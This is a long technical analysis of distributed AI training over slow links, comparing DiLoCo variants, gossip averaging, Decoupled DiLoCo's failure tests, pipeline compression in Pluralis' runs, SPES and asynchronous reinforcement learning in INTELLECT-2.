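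Momentum look-ahead, which Thalaiyasingam Ajanthan and colleagues at Pluralis proposed in 2025, uses the same momentum to compensate for late updates. The fading sum of past updates gives a rough forecast of where the shared model is heading. If a parameter is 10, recent updates have each lowered it by about 1, and a worker will probably miss three updates, the worker can compute its own update as if the parameter were already 7. Ajanthan and colleagues report better results than both synchronous and asynchronous DiLoCo. The forecast should help most when updates consistently point in one direction, and it can't account for a machine unexpectedly going offline for an hour.

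### Gossip averaging

In all of these methods, workers contribute to one shared model. In gossip averaging, each worker instead keeps its own copy of the model and averages it with the copies of a few partners, which change from round to round.

Suppose four workers hold the values 8, 4, 2 and 6. If the first two average their values and the last two do the same, they hold 6, 6, 4 and 4. If each 6 then averages with a 4, everyone holds 5, the overall average, although no worker contacted all the others. With many workers and random pairs, each round roughly halves the variance between the workers' copies of the model, so ten rounds would reduce it about a thousandfold if training stopped during them. Because training continues, the copies keep drifting apart and never agree completely. The advantage is that a slow worker delays only its current partner.

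NoLoCo, which Jari Kolehmainen and colleagues at Gensyn published in 2025, pairs each worker with one randomly chosen partner and modifies the outer momentum to also draw the copies together. In tests on models of 125 million to 6.8 billion parameters, it converged up to 4% faster than DiLoCo. The researchers estimated that for a few hundred chips on the internet, its exchange would take about a tenth as long as DiLoCo's all-reduce. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, which reported the diverging runs with overlapped communication, belongs to the same family.

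Gossip doesn't necessarily reduce traffic. *SPICE*, from November 2026, calculates that with 16 workers, each worker in a ring all-reduce sends 1.875 times the size of the model. A gossip worker that sends its whole model to two partners sends twice the model's size. More partners improve the model but increase traffic, so SPICE sends each partner only some of the parameters. A worker can send one-eighth of the model in total by sending 6.25% of the parameters to each of two partners or 3.125% to each of four.

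Sparse messages are hard to use in gossip because the workers' copies of the model differ. If one worker's parameter goes from 10 to 9 and it sends only the change, −1, a partner whose parameter is 12 would move to 11, leaving the two copies as far apart as before. An earlier method, CHOCO-SGD, has each worker keep track of its partners' models, so its partners must stay fixed. SPICE sends the new value, 9, instead of the change. The partner subtracts this from its own 12 and can correct for the full difference of 3, of which 2 was there before and 1 comes from the sender's step. A worker can use such a message even if it has never exchanged messages with the sender before. SPICE also includes saved error feedback in the values it sends.

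When training a 134-million-parameter model on 2.7 billion tokens with 32 workers, SPICE reached a lower loss than the other gossip methods in the comparison while sending less data. It also kept most of its speed when some links temporarily slowed down. These results are encouraging for pooled compute, but the model was tiny, and gossip makes it harder to identify a single current version of the model.

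### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo keeps a central copy of the model but does not wait for slow or failed sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary training as keeping the same version of the model on every chip at all times, which prevents it from continuing when something breaks. Decoupled DiLoCo lets the versions differ so that training can continue.

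The paper calls its workers, which are large groups of chips, "learners". As in Streaming DiLoCo, they exchange the model in fragments, here 24 of them. Training then goes like this:

1. Each worker trains on its own share of the data without waiting for anyone. After every step, it tells a central synchroniser how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
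2. One fragment is due at every step, so each has its turn once every 24 steps. The synchroniser waits until a minimum quorum of K workers has reported. In most tests, K was 1.
3. If there is time to spare, the synchroniser waits a little longer so that more workers can take part. This is the grace window.
4. It fetches the fragment from every worker that has reported, weights their versions and merges them.
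5. It makes an outer step with Nesterov momentum and sends the new fragment to all workers.
6. Each worker replaces its own version of the fragment and carries on. The whole exchange can take two training steps, during which the workers keep computing.

The grace window depends on how much of those two steps the exchange leaves unused:

spare time = 2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to merge)

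If a step takes 5 seconds, reaching the quorum 1 second and merging 4 seconds, there are 5 seconds to spare. The synchroniser can spend most of that time waiting for late sites without delaying the others.

The weights take account of how much text a worker has processed and how it divided that text into steps:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

For example, worker A takes 24 steps of 1 million tokens each. Its weight is its total tokens times its tokens per step, both in millions, which gives 24 × 1 = 24. Worker B runs at half speed and takes 12 steps of the same size, so its weight is 12 × 1 = 12. Worker C has lost half its chips and takes 24 steps of half a million tokens each. It has processed as much text as B, but its weight is only 12 × 0.5 = 6, because smaller batches give noisier gradients.

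Merging needed some care too. The workers' pseudo-gradients turned out to be nearly perpendicular to one another, and the average of M perpendicular updates of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of √M. With 16 workers, three-quarters of the length disappears. Douillard, Rush and colleagues therefore average the lengths and the directions separately, so the merged update is as long as a typical worker's. For a 2-billion-parameter model and 16 workers, this raised the average text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the vision score from 28.2 to 33.6. (They treat the table that represents tokens, the embedding, with ordinary averaging.)

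A worker that has been away too long has to copy the parameters and Adam's running averages from a healthy worker. It saves the fragments that arrive during the transfer and applies them at the end. The other workers keep training, and the recovery can take at most 24 steps of the synchroniser.

Unlike earlier asynchronous methods, Decoupled DiLoCo never applies a gradient from an older version of the model, because the synchroniser compares each worker's current parameters with its own. But a worker that hasn't yet received the latest fragment still holds something close to the old one, and including it in the merge pulls the shared model back towards that older version.

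### Simulated failures

In the main test, Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens while simulating chip failures. They assumed that each chip fails about once a year, so a cluster of 150,000 chips would have a failure every three and a half minutes, and one of 1.2 million chips would have one every 26 seconds. The actual experiments used on the order of a thousand chips, and the team shrank the batch to match the effect failures would have had at the larger scale.

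The Decoupled DiLoCo paper compares methods by goodput, the share of paid-for machine time spent on useful training steps. Ordinary data parallelism stops entirely when a chip fails. An "elastic" version drops the affected group of chips and continues with the rest, but the whole cluster has to pause to reconfigure. With Decoupled DiLoCo, only the worker with the broken chip has to pause.

| Simulated chips | Data parallelism | Elastic data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 workers |
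|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

Eight workers with 1.2 million chips between them have the same goodput as a single elastic cluster of 150,000 chips. This is expected, since each worker is a cluster of that size whose failures no longer affect the others. At this scale, at least one of the eight workers was training at all times.

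Model quality hardly changed. With failures at the 1.2-million-chip rate, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.6 on vision benchmarks, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for elastic data parallelism. A mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 billion active parameters gave similar results. After a light version of the training that turns a base model into an assistant, the 5-billion-parameter model trained through failures did worse than the ordinary one on a knowledge test (18.3 against 21.4) but better on school mathematics (28.7 against 23.8). Differences of this size in both directions look more like noise than a pattern.

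The chart in Google's announcement, by Douillard, shows a wider gap, with 88% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 27% for data parallelism without elasticity. The fairer baseline is the 58% for data parallelism with elasticity, since the paper credits the elastic method to Google's own Gemini 2.5 work. Decoupled DiLoCo does 3.3 times as much useful work with the same chips as the 27% baseline, but only 1.5 times as much as the 58% one.

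Even that gain depends on the failure rate, which the paper describes as arbitrary. Meta's Llama 3.1 run had eight interruptions a day on some 16,000 GPUs, or one per GPU every five and a half years. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail as often as about 220,000 do in the simulation. Interpolating between the simulated cluster sizes gives a goodput of roughly 85% for elastic data parallelism and about 97% for Decoupled DiLoCo. An operator with a billion-dollar cluster would still want the extra 12 percentage points, but they are a much weaker reason to change training methods than the gain in the simulation.

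The team also varied the number of workers and the amount of text. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on only 26 billion tokens scored 38.2 on vision with data parallelism, 37.6 with eight workers and 33.6 with sixteen. With 1.3 trillion tokens, eight workers did slightly better than data parallelism on both text and vision. Longer training therefore seems to make up for splitting the work among eight workers, although 650 tokens per parameter is far more than most of the scaling experiments use. Nobody has run the same comparison with sixteen workers.

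### Mixed chips and distant regions

Old hardware can cause delays too, not only failures. In another test, the eight workers were split evenly between two generations of Google's TPU chips. (These are the v5e and v5p in the paper's text, but the v6e and v5p in its table and in the announcement.) The slowest worker was 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added random differences of another 10%. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter model under three rules.

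| When the synchroniser merges | Goodput | Text score | Vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After all eight workers report | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| As soon as one reports | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| After one reports, plus a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

In the middle row, merges happen without any waiting. Every chip stays busy, but most merges include only one worker, and the model is much worse. A short grace window recovers nearly all of the lost quality without taking up machine time. The window works here because the workers finish at almost the same time. A gaming card that took ten times as long as the others would miss most windows, even long ones.

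In a test over real distances, the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight workers in four regions of the United States, connected at 2 to 5 Gbps according to Douillard. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight workers in one place, because each exchange fitted inside a single step of computation. According to the announcement, data parallelism over the same links was more than 20 times slower. The paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", since anyone planning to use data parallelism across regions would reserve more bandwidth first. It reports speeds for this run but no benchmark scores.

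In simulations of the 5-billion-parameter model with eight data centres and one-second steps, keeping chips computing 95% of the time requires 198 Gbps under data parallelism and 3.3 Gbps under Decoupled DiLoCo. If the synchroniser compresses updates to 4 bits per number, Decoupled DiLoCo needs only 0.84 Gbps, the figure in Google's chart. In tests on a smaller model, 4-bit compression raised the loss by only 0.09%, but 2-bit compression raised it by 32%. At 2 bits, the simple rounding used here therefore performs much worse than MuLoCo's fitted levels with error feedback.

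### Spare chips for part of a run

One experiment bears on whether spare compute is useful. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 128 billion tokens with four permanent workers. Extra workers joined and left at intervals, as they might if chips that serve customers during the day were free at night. Depending on the run, the number of workers rose from four to five, six, eight or sixteen. Every run used the same text and the same total compute, with half of that compute used while the extra workers were present.

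| Extra workers | Time, data parallelism | Time, Decoupled DiLoCo | Change in loss, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| 25% | 1.07 | 0.90 | +0.09% |
| 50% | 1.09 | 0.83 | −0.01% |
| 100% | 1.02 | 0.75 | +0.08% |
| 300% | 0.80 | 0.62 | +0.23% |

With 12 extra workers, the run finished in 0.62 of the original time, which is as fast as it could be. The four permanent workers do half of the work alone, which always takes 0.5, and all sixteen do the other half in a quarter of the usual time, or 0.125. The extra workers were therefore present for only a fifth of the run. The other times in the column also match this arithmetic, so extra workers seem to have joined and left without slowing the run.

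Data-parallel training got slower with a few extra workers and sped up only with the largest group of them. It has to pause whenever a worker joins, until that worker has a copy of the model, and each step takes longer when gradients travel over links with no reserved bandwidth.

Average text scores stayed within a point of those from the run without extra workers. In the largest case, the loss rose by 0.23%, which would take about 5% more compute to offset, by the rough conversion from Charles and colleagues' small models. A company with idle chips would use that much more compute to finish 38% sooner.

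The team also tried using the extra compute to train on more text while keeping the number of steps fixed. With 300% extra workers for half the steps, the run used 2.5 times as much compute and the loss fell by 1.3%, but text scores barely changed. The same conversion suggests that training a somewhat larger model could achieve this reduction in loss with about 1.3 times the compute. So workers that join for only part of a run are much more useful for shortening it than for improving a model whose size is already fixed, at least at this scale.

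The experiment strongly supports the method for a company that wants to use its own spare chips. It is less informative about pools, because each extra worker was a group of data-centre chips that could hold the whole model. A newcomer also has to receive the parameters and both of Adam's averages, which come to 24 gigabytes for 2 billion parameters at 32 bits each. Another participant would need 53 minutes to send them over a 60 Mbps home connection. At 5 seconds per step, Decoupled DiLoCo's limit of 24 steps allows two minutes.

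### Hundreds of workers, home connections and frontier models

In November 2026, the company Core Automation went further in distance and model size when it trained a model with about 32 billion parameters at two sites 9,000 miles apart, over a 25 Gbps link. Light in glass fibre covers that distance in about 72 milliseconds. Sending 32 billion numbers over such a link takes about 20 seconds at 16 bits each, or about 5 seconds at 4 bits. An operator who can rent the line can therefore put two sites almost anywhere on Earth. However, two workers are the easiest case for every method of this kind.

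DiLoCoX, a method from 2025, was tested on a model with 107 billion parameters. Its developers limited the links between workers to 1 Gbps in software and reported that training ran 357 times faster than with an ordinary all-reduce, with little harm to convergence. Import AI (2025) notes that they trained the model only partially, so the test is stronger evidence of speed than of the quality of a finished model.

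No one has tested asynchronous training with hundreds of workers on a large model. Decoupled DiLoCo tested up to sixteen workers, and quality had begun to slip by then. SPICE used 128, but its model was small enough to fit on a phone. A quorum of one is also poorly suited to a pool of strangers, since it can let a single participant decide an update.

Home connections are also untested, at least for pretraining. Machines in people's homes join and leave during a run, and Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* says their connections "stall without warning", so they need asynchronous methods more than Google's data centres do. But Decoupled DiLoCo still sends the whole model every 24 steps. For a model with 5 billion parameters, sent at 4 bits per parameter, and steps of 5 seconds, that takes 0.17 Gbps, almost three times a typical home upload speed. The worker also needs about 80 gigabytes of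 fast memory.

A model of DeepSeek-V3's size would need 5.6 Gbps per worker at 4 bits, if each worker could match the 20-second steps of DeepSeek's cluster. That is little more than Google used between its four regions, so bandwidth is unlikely to be the obstacle for linked data centres. It is less certain that quality would hold up at that size, because Google's largest benchmark comparison with data parallelism used a model with 9 billion parameters, about one-seventy-fifth as many as DeepSeek-V3 has.

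## Splitting one model across many machines

In DiLoCo and its relatives, every worker holds a complete copy of the model, so the smallest worker limits the model's size. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory can train 1.5 billion parameters and a server with eight H100s can train 40 billion, with no room left for activations. Larger models need at least this many machines:

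| Parameters | Memory | 24 GB gaming cards | Servers with eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 billion | 138 GB | 6 | 1 |
| 70 billion | 1,120 GB | 47 | 2 |
| 1 trillion | 16,000 GB | 667 | 25 |

The eight B200s that Covenant AI expected from each participant have about 1,440 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for all 72 billion parameters. A small machine can move the optimiser's numbers to its ordinary memory, which leaves about 4 bytes per parameter on the card and lets it hold a model roughly four times as large. A pool of small machines has to split any model larger than that.

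### Pipelines over the internet

Over slow links, the usual choice is pipeline parallelism, which puts a few consecutive layers on each machine. Splitting every layer across the machines requires them all to exchange data for each layer. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) identifies this exchange as the central reason that clusters need fast links.

Even a pipeline's messages are large. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens and a width of 5,120, the activations total 671 megabits at 32 bits per number, which takes 3.4 seconds to send over a 200 Mbps link. A gaming card may need only 0.3 seconds to process the same sequence. Gradients of the same size then travel back through every stage.

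A single sequence also occupies only one stage at a time. If all stages are equally fast and the pipeline empties after each batch, the share of time a machine spends idle is

(stages − 1) / (stages − 1 + sequences)

In a chain of seven stages, each machine is idle 86% of the time when a batch has one sequence, 50% when it has six and 9% when it has sixty. If one machine leaves a simple chain, the whole chain stops.

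In *SWARM Parallelism*, Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) dealt with departures by having several machines hold each stage. Each sequence takes a partly random route through the available machines, and the system rebalances the stages when a machine fails. They trained a language model on cheap T4 GPUs that the cloud provider could reclaim at any time, over links slower than 200 Mbps. The model shared parameters across layers, so it had 1 billion instead of about 13 billion. This made slow links easier to tolerate, because the model did far more arithmetic than its size in memory suggests.

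### When larger layers help

Ryabinin and colleagues also gave the main theoretical reason for optimism, the square-cube law. A layer of width d receives d numbers per token and multiplies them by tables with about 12d² entries in total. Doubling the width doubles the message but quadruples the arithmetic, so the link has twice as long to carry each number. (The name comes from multiplying two square tables, which takes about d³ operations on d² numbers.)

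The next table shows the bandwidth at which sending the activations forward takes as long as computing them. The figures are for uncompressed 32-bit numbers and a card that sustains 50 trillion operations per second.

| Width | Training memory for four layers | Bandwidth with four layers per card | Bandwidth with 1.5 billion parameters per card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 3 GB | 8.1 Gbps | 1.1 Gbps |
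| 4,096 | 13 GB | 4.1 Gbps | 2.2 Gbps |
| 8,192 | 52 GB | 2.0 Gbps | 4.4 Gbps |
| 16,384 | 206 GB | 1.0 Gbps | 8.7 Gbps |

With four layers per card, wider models need less bandwidth, as the law predicts. But they also need more memory. A 24-gigabyte card holds 1.5 billion parameters whatever the width, so it does the same arithmetic per token while its messages get longer. (At a width of 16,384, it can't hold even half a layer.)

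*Agora*, the technical report on Pluralis' training system (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), argues that communication gets easier as models grow. Its calculation allows for limited memory by adding stages, but keeps the number of layers per stage constant. That works if participants' machines gain memory as the model grows. If the pool still consists of the same gaming cards, each has to take fewer layers, and communication gets harder instead. Long's proposal to make models deeper instead of wider avoids this problem, but lowers quality by an unknown amount.

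### Confining activations to a subspace

In every row of the table, the card needs far more bandwidth than a home connection provides, so the activations have to shrink. Ordinary compression works badly on them. When compression drops part of a gradient, the worker can send that part later, but an activation goes straight into the next layer, and the error carries into every later layer. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) tried to compress activations a hundredfold with top-k and low-rank methods, and training failed to converge. Quantisation can't reach that ratio, because a 16-bit number can shrink at most 16-fold, to one bit.

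Their own method, which Pluralis also calls Protocol Models, changes the model so that there is less to send. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its output to a running total that starts from fixed values for each token. Ramasinghe and colleagues allow the layers to add only combinations of a few shared directions. If E is the table of starting values, U the table of k directions and X the activations, the machines do the following:

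send C = (X − E) × U

rebuild X = E + C × Uᵀ

For example, suppose a token has three numbers, starting at (5, 1, 2), and the only permitted direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). One layer adds 10 times this direction and the next subtracts 5 times it, which gives (8, 5, 2). The sender subtracts the starting values, finds that the remainder is 5 times the direction, and sends the single number 5. The receiver knows the starting values and the direction, so it can rebuild all three numbers exactly. Gradients travel back in the same compressed form.

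With a width of 4,096 and 40 directions, messages are about 102 times smaller. The transfer loses no information, but the layers can change the running total in only 40 of 4,096 directions. Ramasinghe and colleagues defend this restriction by showing that the corresponding parts of ordinary models concentrate on a few directions during training anyway.

They tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter model with 64 L4 GPUs, which are modest data-centre chips, in four regions across North America, Europe and Asia. Each of the 32 stages held one layer, and neighbouring stages were always in different regions, connected by links of 60 to 350 Mbps. Training ran as fast as on the same chips in a single region with links of at least 16 Gbps, and 13 times faster than without compression. Slow chips make this easier because they leave more time for each transfer. In a separate test, a 640-million-parameter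 model trained on 12 billion tokens reached a perplexity of 12.53 with compression and 12.61 without it.

### Pluralis' public runs

Pluralis has since opened three runs to outside contributors. The compute figures for the first and last use the six-operations rule.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
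| Pluralis-8B | May to June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² FLOP |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ FLOP |

Node0 accepted GPUs with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, according to *Pluralis Node0-7.5B*, a guide from the GPU rental company Spheron. Node0 showed that volunteers could train a split model, but it used only about five tokens per parameter, far too few for a good model of that size. Its machines also had to exchange compressed gradients at every step, which Avraham and colleagues say became the main bottleneck. Like Node0, Pluralis-13B was a systems test. Its machines sent activations directly to one another instead of through coordinating machines, according to Pluralis.

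Pluralis-8B is the most informative of the three. It ran for 40 days and used about half as much compute as INTELLECT-1. Pluralis split the model into seven stages, and 330 outside machines took part over the run, with at most about 60 at a time. Each needed at least 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, a 200 Mbps download speed and a latency of no more than 80 milliseconds. Pluralis admitted consumer and workstation cards and one modest data-centre chip, the L40S. But the median machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which suggests that many were servers rather than home computers.

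Pluralis ran the first and last stages, which had 30% of the run's computing power, and kept four machines in each of the five middle stages. If these used the same cards as its other machines, Pluralis supplied more than half of the total. Its machines also did all the parameter averaging, so the run depended on the company throughout.

The copies of each stage trained independently and averaged 5% of their parameters in the background every 20 steps, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps. When an average arrived, a machine added only the correction to its current values, which preserved the progress made in the meantime. In tests with 1 billion parameters, training slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed the averaging.

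The run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of theoretical computing power as an H100 cluster training a similar model. That is impressive for training over the internet, although GPUs in the middle stages were busy less than half the time. Contributors gained no speed from bandwidth above 200 Mbps, but they were about 40% slower at the highest latencies than at the lowest, partly because the more distant machines also tended to have slower GPUs.

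Each sequence made 14 round trips, one for each stage in each direction. At the contributors' median latency of 28 milliseconds, these together take 0.4 seconds. Pluralis kept machines busy during such delays by having about 745 sequences in progress at once, more than a third of the 2,048 in a batch. A pipeline with many more stages would need more sequences in progress, and eventually more than a batch contains.

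The run survived 607 departures because other machines held the same layers. But every stage has to process every sequence, so losing many machines from one stage slows all the others, as happened around step 38,000. A replacement usually spent 400 steps receiving averaged parameters and another 100 warming up its optimiser before it contributed fully. At about 50 seconds per step, that takes about seven hours, so someone who lends a card for eight hours overnight would contribute fully for about one hour.

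### What the restriction costs

Pluralis-8B's loss stayed close to that of a reference run in a cluster, though Avraham and colleagues stopped the reference run after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The comparison shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but it doesn't measure the effect of compression, because the reference model had the same restricted layers and sparse averaging.

Aboudib, Brady and colleagues (2026) at Macrocosmos AI, a rival company, measured how much Pluralis' compression raises the loss. In *ResBM*, they trained models with 2 and 3.5 billion parameters using Pluralis' published code. With eight or more stages, the loss was eventually 0.40 to 0.45 higher than without compression, and the gap was still growing. Their own method adds a small trained compressor and decompressor at each stage boundary and lets a few activations through unchanged. Its gap stayed at 0.24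 to 0.30 because it leaves the layers unrestricted. SWARM's older compression layers, which have no such bypass, failed to train at 100-fold compression with eight stages and AdamW.

On a copy of Pluralis-8B's seven-stage layout, trained on 11 billion tokens, Pluralis' method gave a loss 0.19 higher than uncompressed training, and the new method gave a loss 0.15 higher. If the uncompressed loss was between 2.5 and 3, a gap of 0.19 corresponds to roughly a fourfold difference in compute, based on the conversion from Charles and colleagues' small models. This probably overstates the extra compute needed, because loss is still falling quickly this early in training, but the gap may grow later.

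Aboudib and colleagues are promoting a competing method, ran each configuration only once and used very small batches in most tests. But they also report a penalty for their own method, and their results make Pluralis' claim of no degradation hard to accept for long runs. The extra compute needed to make up for compression may well exceed the compute that the Pluralis-8B run lost to idle machines.

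### Placing experts on different machines

A pool could also split a mixture-of-experts model by placing each expert on a different machine. Tokens would then have to cross slow links in every layer, whereas DeepSeek's cluster had fast links for this traffic.

SPES, a method from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the phone maker OPPO, avoids this traffic (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*). Every worker holds the whole model but trains only the shared layers and its own experts. The other experts on that worker still process tokens but stay frozen until the next synchronisation, when the workers average the shared layers and copy each expert from the worker that trained it.

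Frozen experts need no gradients or optimiser averages. With S shared parameters, X expert parameters and Xᵢ of those assigned to worker i, the worker stores this many numbers, not counting activations:

- DiLoCo: 4 × (S + X)
- SPES: 4 × S + X + 3 × Xᵢ

For a model with 2 billion parameters and 16 workers, SPES cut memory use from 55 gigabytes to 35, so training fitted on 48-gigabyte cards. Total traffic fell by a third. It can't fall by more than half, because each worker still has to download every expert. Each worker also stores all the parameters, so memory use can't fall by more than a factor of four. SPES therefore allows larger models, but memory still limits their size.

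Its main drawback is that an expert learns only from the tokens on its own worker, which with 16 workers is about one-sixteenth of the tokens it processes. Zhang and colleagues compensate by partly merging similar experts early in training. In tests with 1 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens, this raised the average benchmark score from 48.99 to 50.95, compared with 50.02 for ordinary training and 49.79 for DiLoCo.

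They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, with results similar to those of other models its size. A 9-billion-parameter model did better, but it started from Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, which had already been trained on 36 trillion tokens. The paper describes the 2-billion-parameter run as using internet connections, but the machines had 17 Gbps Ethernet, almost 300 times a typical home upload speed.

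### Fewer copies to merge

Splitting a model lets small machines take part and also reduces the number of copies the pool has to merge. A pool of 10,000 gaming cards would have 10,000 copies to merge if each card trained a whole model, but about 213 if 47 cards shared each copy of a 70-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI's rule, which was too optimistic for small models, gives a compute penalty of 6 for 10,000 copies and 2.8 for 213.

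Splitting a model across fewer, larger machines offers the same benefit with fewer drawbacks. Two servers with eight H100s each can hold the same 70-billion-parameter model as 47 RTX 4090 gaming cards, with one slow link instead of 46 and about twice the computing power. An organiser who can attract such servers has little reason to split a model until it is too large for one of them, and should then use as few stages as possible.

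## Reinforcement learning on scattered machines

In pretraining, where a model learns to predict text, every machine's work changes parameters that all the others need. Splitting models, compressing updates and merging copies all deal with this problem. Reinforcement learning, which developers use after pretraining to improve a model's answers, is easier to divide because most of the machines only have to produce answers and never need to contact one another.

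### Generate, score, update

One step of reinforcement learning goes like this:

1. The current model attempts a set of tasks, usually several times each. An attempt, or rollout, can run to tens of thousands of tokens because the model writes out its reasoning.
2. A program gives every rollout a score, called the reward. It might compare a mathematical answer with the correct one or run tests on a piece of code.
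3. A trainer, which is usually a small cluster, updates the model using the scored rollouts and sends the new parameters to the machines that generate.

GRPO, a popular algorithm for the third stage, compares each rollout with other attempts at the same task. In its simplest form:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so right answers have an advantage of 0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. The update makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

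Rollouts are much smaller than gradients. At 4 bytes per token, a rollout of 10,000 tokens is 40 kilobytes, which a 60 Mbps home connection can upload in about 5 milliseconds. A pretraining worker sending an uncompressed 16-bit update for a model with 32 billion parameters would have to upload 64 gigabytes. The largest transfers in reinforcement learning happen when the generating machines download the new model, and home connections download faster than they upload.

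Generation also takes up most of the machine time. *DORA* (2026), which describes a training system for large clusters, reports that generation takes 50 to 80% of each step, and Pluralis says the share often exceeds 90% when models reason at length or use tools. A model writes one token at a time and has to read all its parameters from memory for each one. With 32 billion parameters at 16 bits, an H100 needs about 19 milliseconds to read them and less than a tenth of a millisecond for the arithmetic. Generating many answers at once lets them share each reading, but the chips still spend much of their time waiting for memory. That is why, as Epoch AI notes, generation can take more chip time than training despite needing less arithmetic.

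This makes consumer hardware more competitive. By Long's figures, an Apple M3 Max reads its memory at about an eighth the speed of an H100, a much smaller gap than in arithmetic speed.

### Learning from an outdated model's answers

If the three stages run strictly one after another, the trainer is idle during generation and the other machines are idle during training. All the machines also have to wait for the longest answer to finish. According to *DORA*, the longest 1% of answers can be more than ten times as long as the median, and a developer can't drop them without losing the most valuable reasoning.

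In asynchronous reinforcement learning, machines keep generating with an older version of the model while the trainer works on the next one. The trainer then learns from answers that are a few steps out of date. If it is never to wait, the lag has to be at least

(time to send out the model + time to collect a checked batch) / time per training step

Old answers are slightly misleading, because they show how often a previous version of the model would have written each token. The usual correction is to multiply each token's influence by a ratio:

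ratio = probability under the current model / probability under the model that wrote it

If the old model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.3, training weights the token by the ratio of the two, 1.5, because the current model would write it 1.5 times as often. A token whose probability rose from 0.001 to 0.1 would get a weight of 100, and a few such tokens can wreck the model. Standard GRPO limits large ratios in right answers but not in wrong ones. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) traced many of their training failures to this gap and capped the ratio for wrong answers at 4.

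However, their ratio corrected for only part of the lag. It compared the current model with the one at the start of the training step, not the one that had written the answers, so it covered only the eight updates within each step. Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-3, used a ratio that covered the whole lag. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes ignoring any token whose ratio was below 0.5 or above 5, and discarding any rollout written by more than eight versions of the model. Even fresh answers needed the correction, because generation software and training software calculate slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. If uncorrected, this mismatch could crash a run after several days.

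The tolerable lag seems to depend on the algorithm. Before INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with lags of up to four steps, and its rewards rose as quickly as in synchronous training. Answers in that test were limited to about 2,000 tokens, so it is weak evidence about long reasoning. When Senghaas and colleagues tried a lag of eight steps, training suddenly collapsed with the GSPO algorithm but not with CISPO. *RollArt* (2025) reports a week-long production run with a limited lag on 3,000 GPUs, which trained a much larger mixture-of-experts model with hundreds of billions of parameters. In smaller tests, the same system completed steps 1.3 to 2 times as fast as the alternatives.

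### INTELLECT-2

In 2025, Prime Intellect used this method to train a 32-billion-parameter model with machines from outside contributors. Training started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba had already trained with reinforcement learning. According to the launch announcement, *INTELLECT-2*, anyone with suitable hardware could join, and four RTX 3090 gaming cards were enough. Epoch AI counts more than 800 machines in the run. The acknowledgements in the project's paper name only 18 contributors, so unless that list is very incomplete, some of them must have brought dozens of machines each.

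Contributors only generated and scored answers. A trusted cluster did all the training, and the relay servers, the checking machines and the software that assigned work were also under central control.

The 285,000 tasks were 259,000 mathematics and 26,000 programming problems. A program that failed any test received no reward, so that the model couldn't gain by memorising a few test cases. Prime Intellect also wanted users to be able to choose the length of the model's reasoning, so each prompt set a target number of tokens, and the reward fell by 0.0003 for every token above or below it. A right answer that missed the target by 1,000 tokens scored 0.7 instead of 1.

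In each step, the contributors' machines supplied 16 answers to each of 256 problems, and the trainer made eight updates from them. If all the answers to a problem received the same reward, the trainer discarded them and the machines generated more until the batch was full.

After each step, a system called SHARDCAST sent out the new 62-gigabyte model. It cut the file into pieces and sent them through relay servers, which forwarded each piece without waiting for the rest. Contributors' machines chose relays at random, weighted towards faster ones, and checked the assembled file against a checksum from the trainer. A broadcast took 14 minutes on average, or 590 Mbps per machine.

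In the main run, the trainer had enough checked answers 29 minutes after a broadcast ended, and a training step took 21 minutes. With a 14-minute broadcast, the formula above gives a necessary lag of (14 + 29) / 21, or almost exactly two steps, which is what Prime Intellect used. At SpeedOf.Me's median US download speed of 143.5 Mbps, the broadcast would have taken 58 minutes and the necessary lag would have been about four steps. So for a model of this size, home downloads look slow but usable.

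Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation used 4.5 times as much compute as training, which they round to four elsewhere in the paper. The figure probably compares the machines' capacity rather than the operations they carried out. Generating a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on it, so a ratio of 4.5 in operations would mean that the machines generated more than 13 answers for every one the trainer used.

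### Checking answers from strangers

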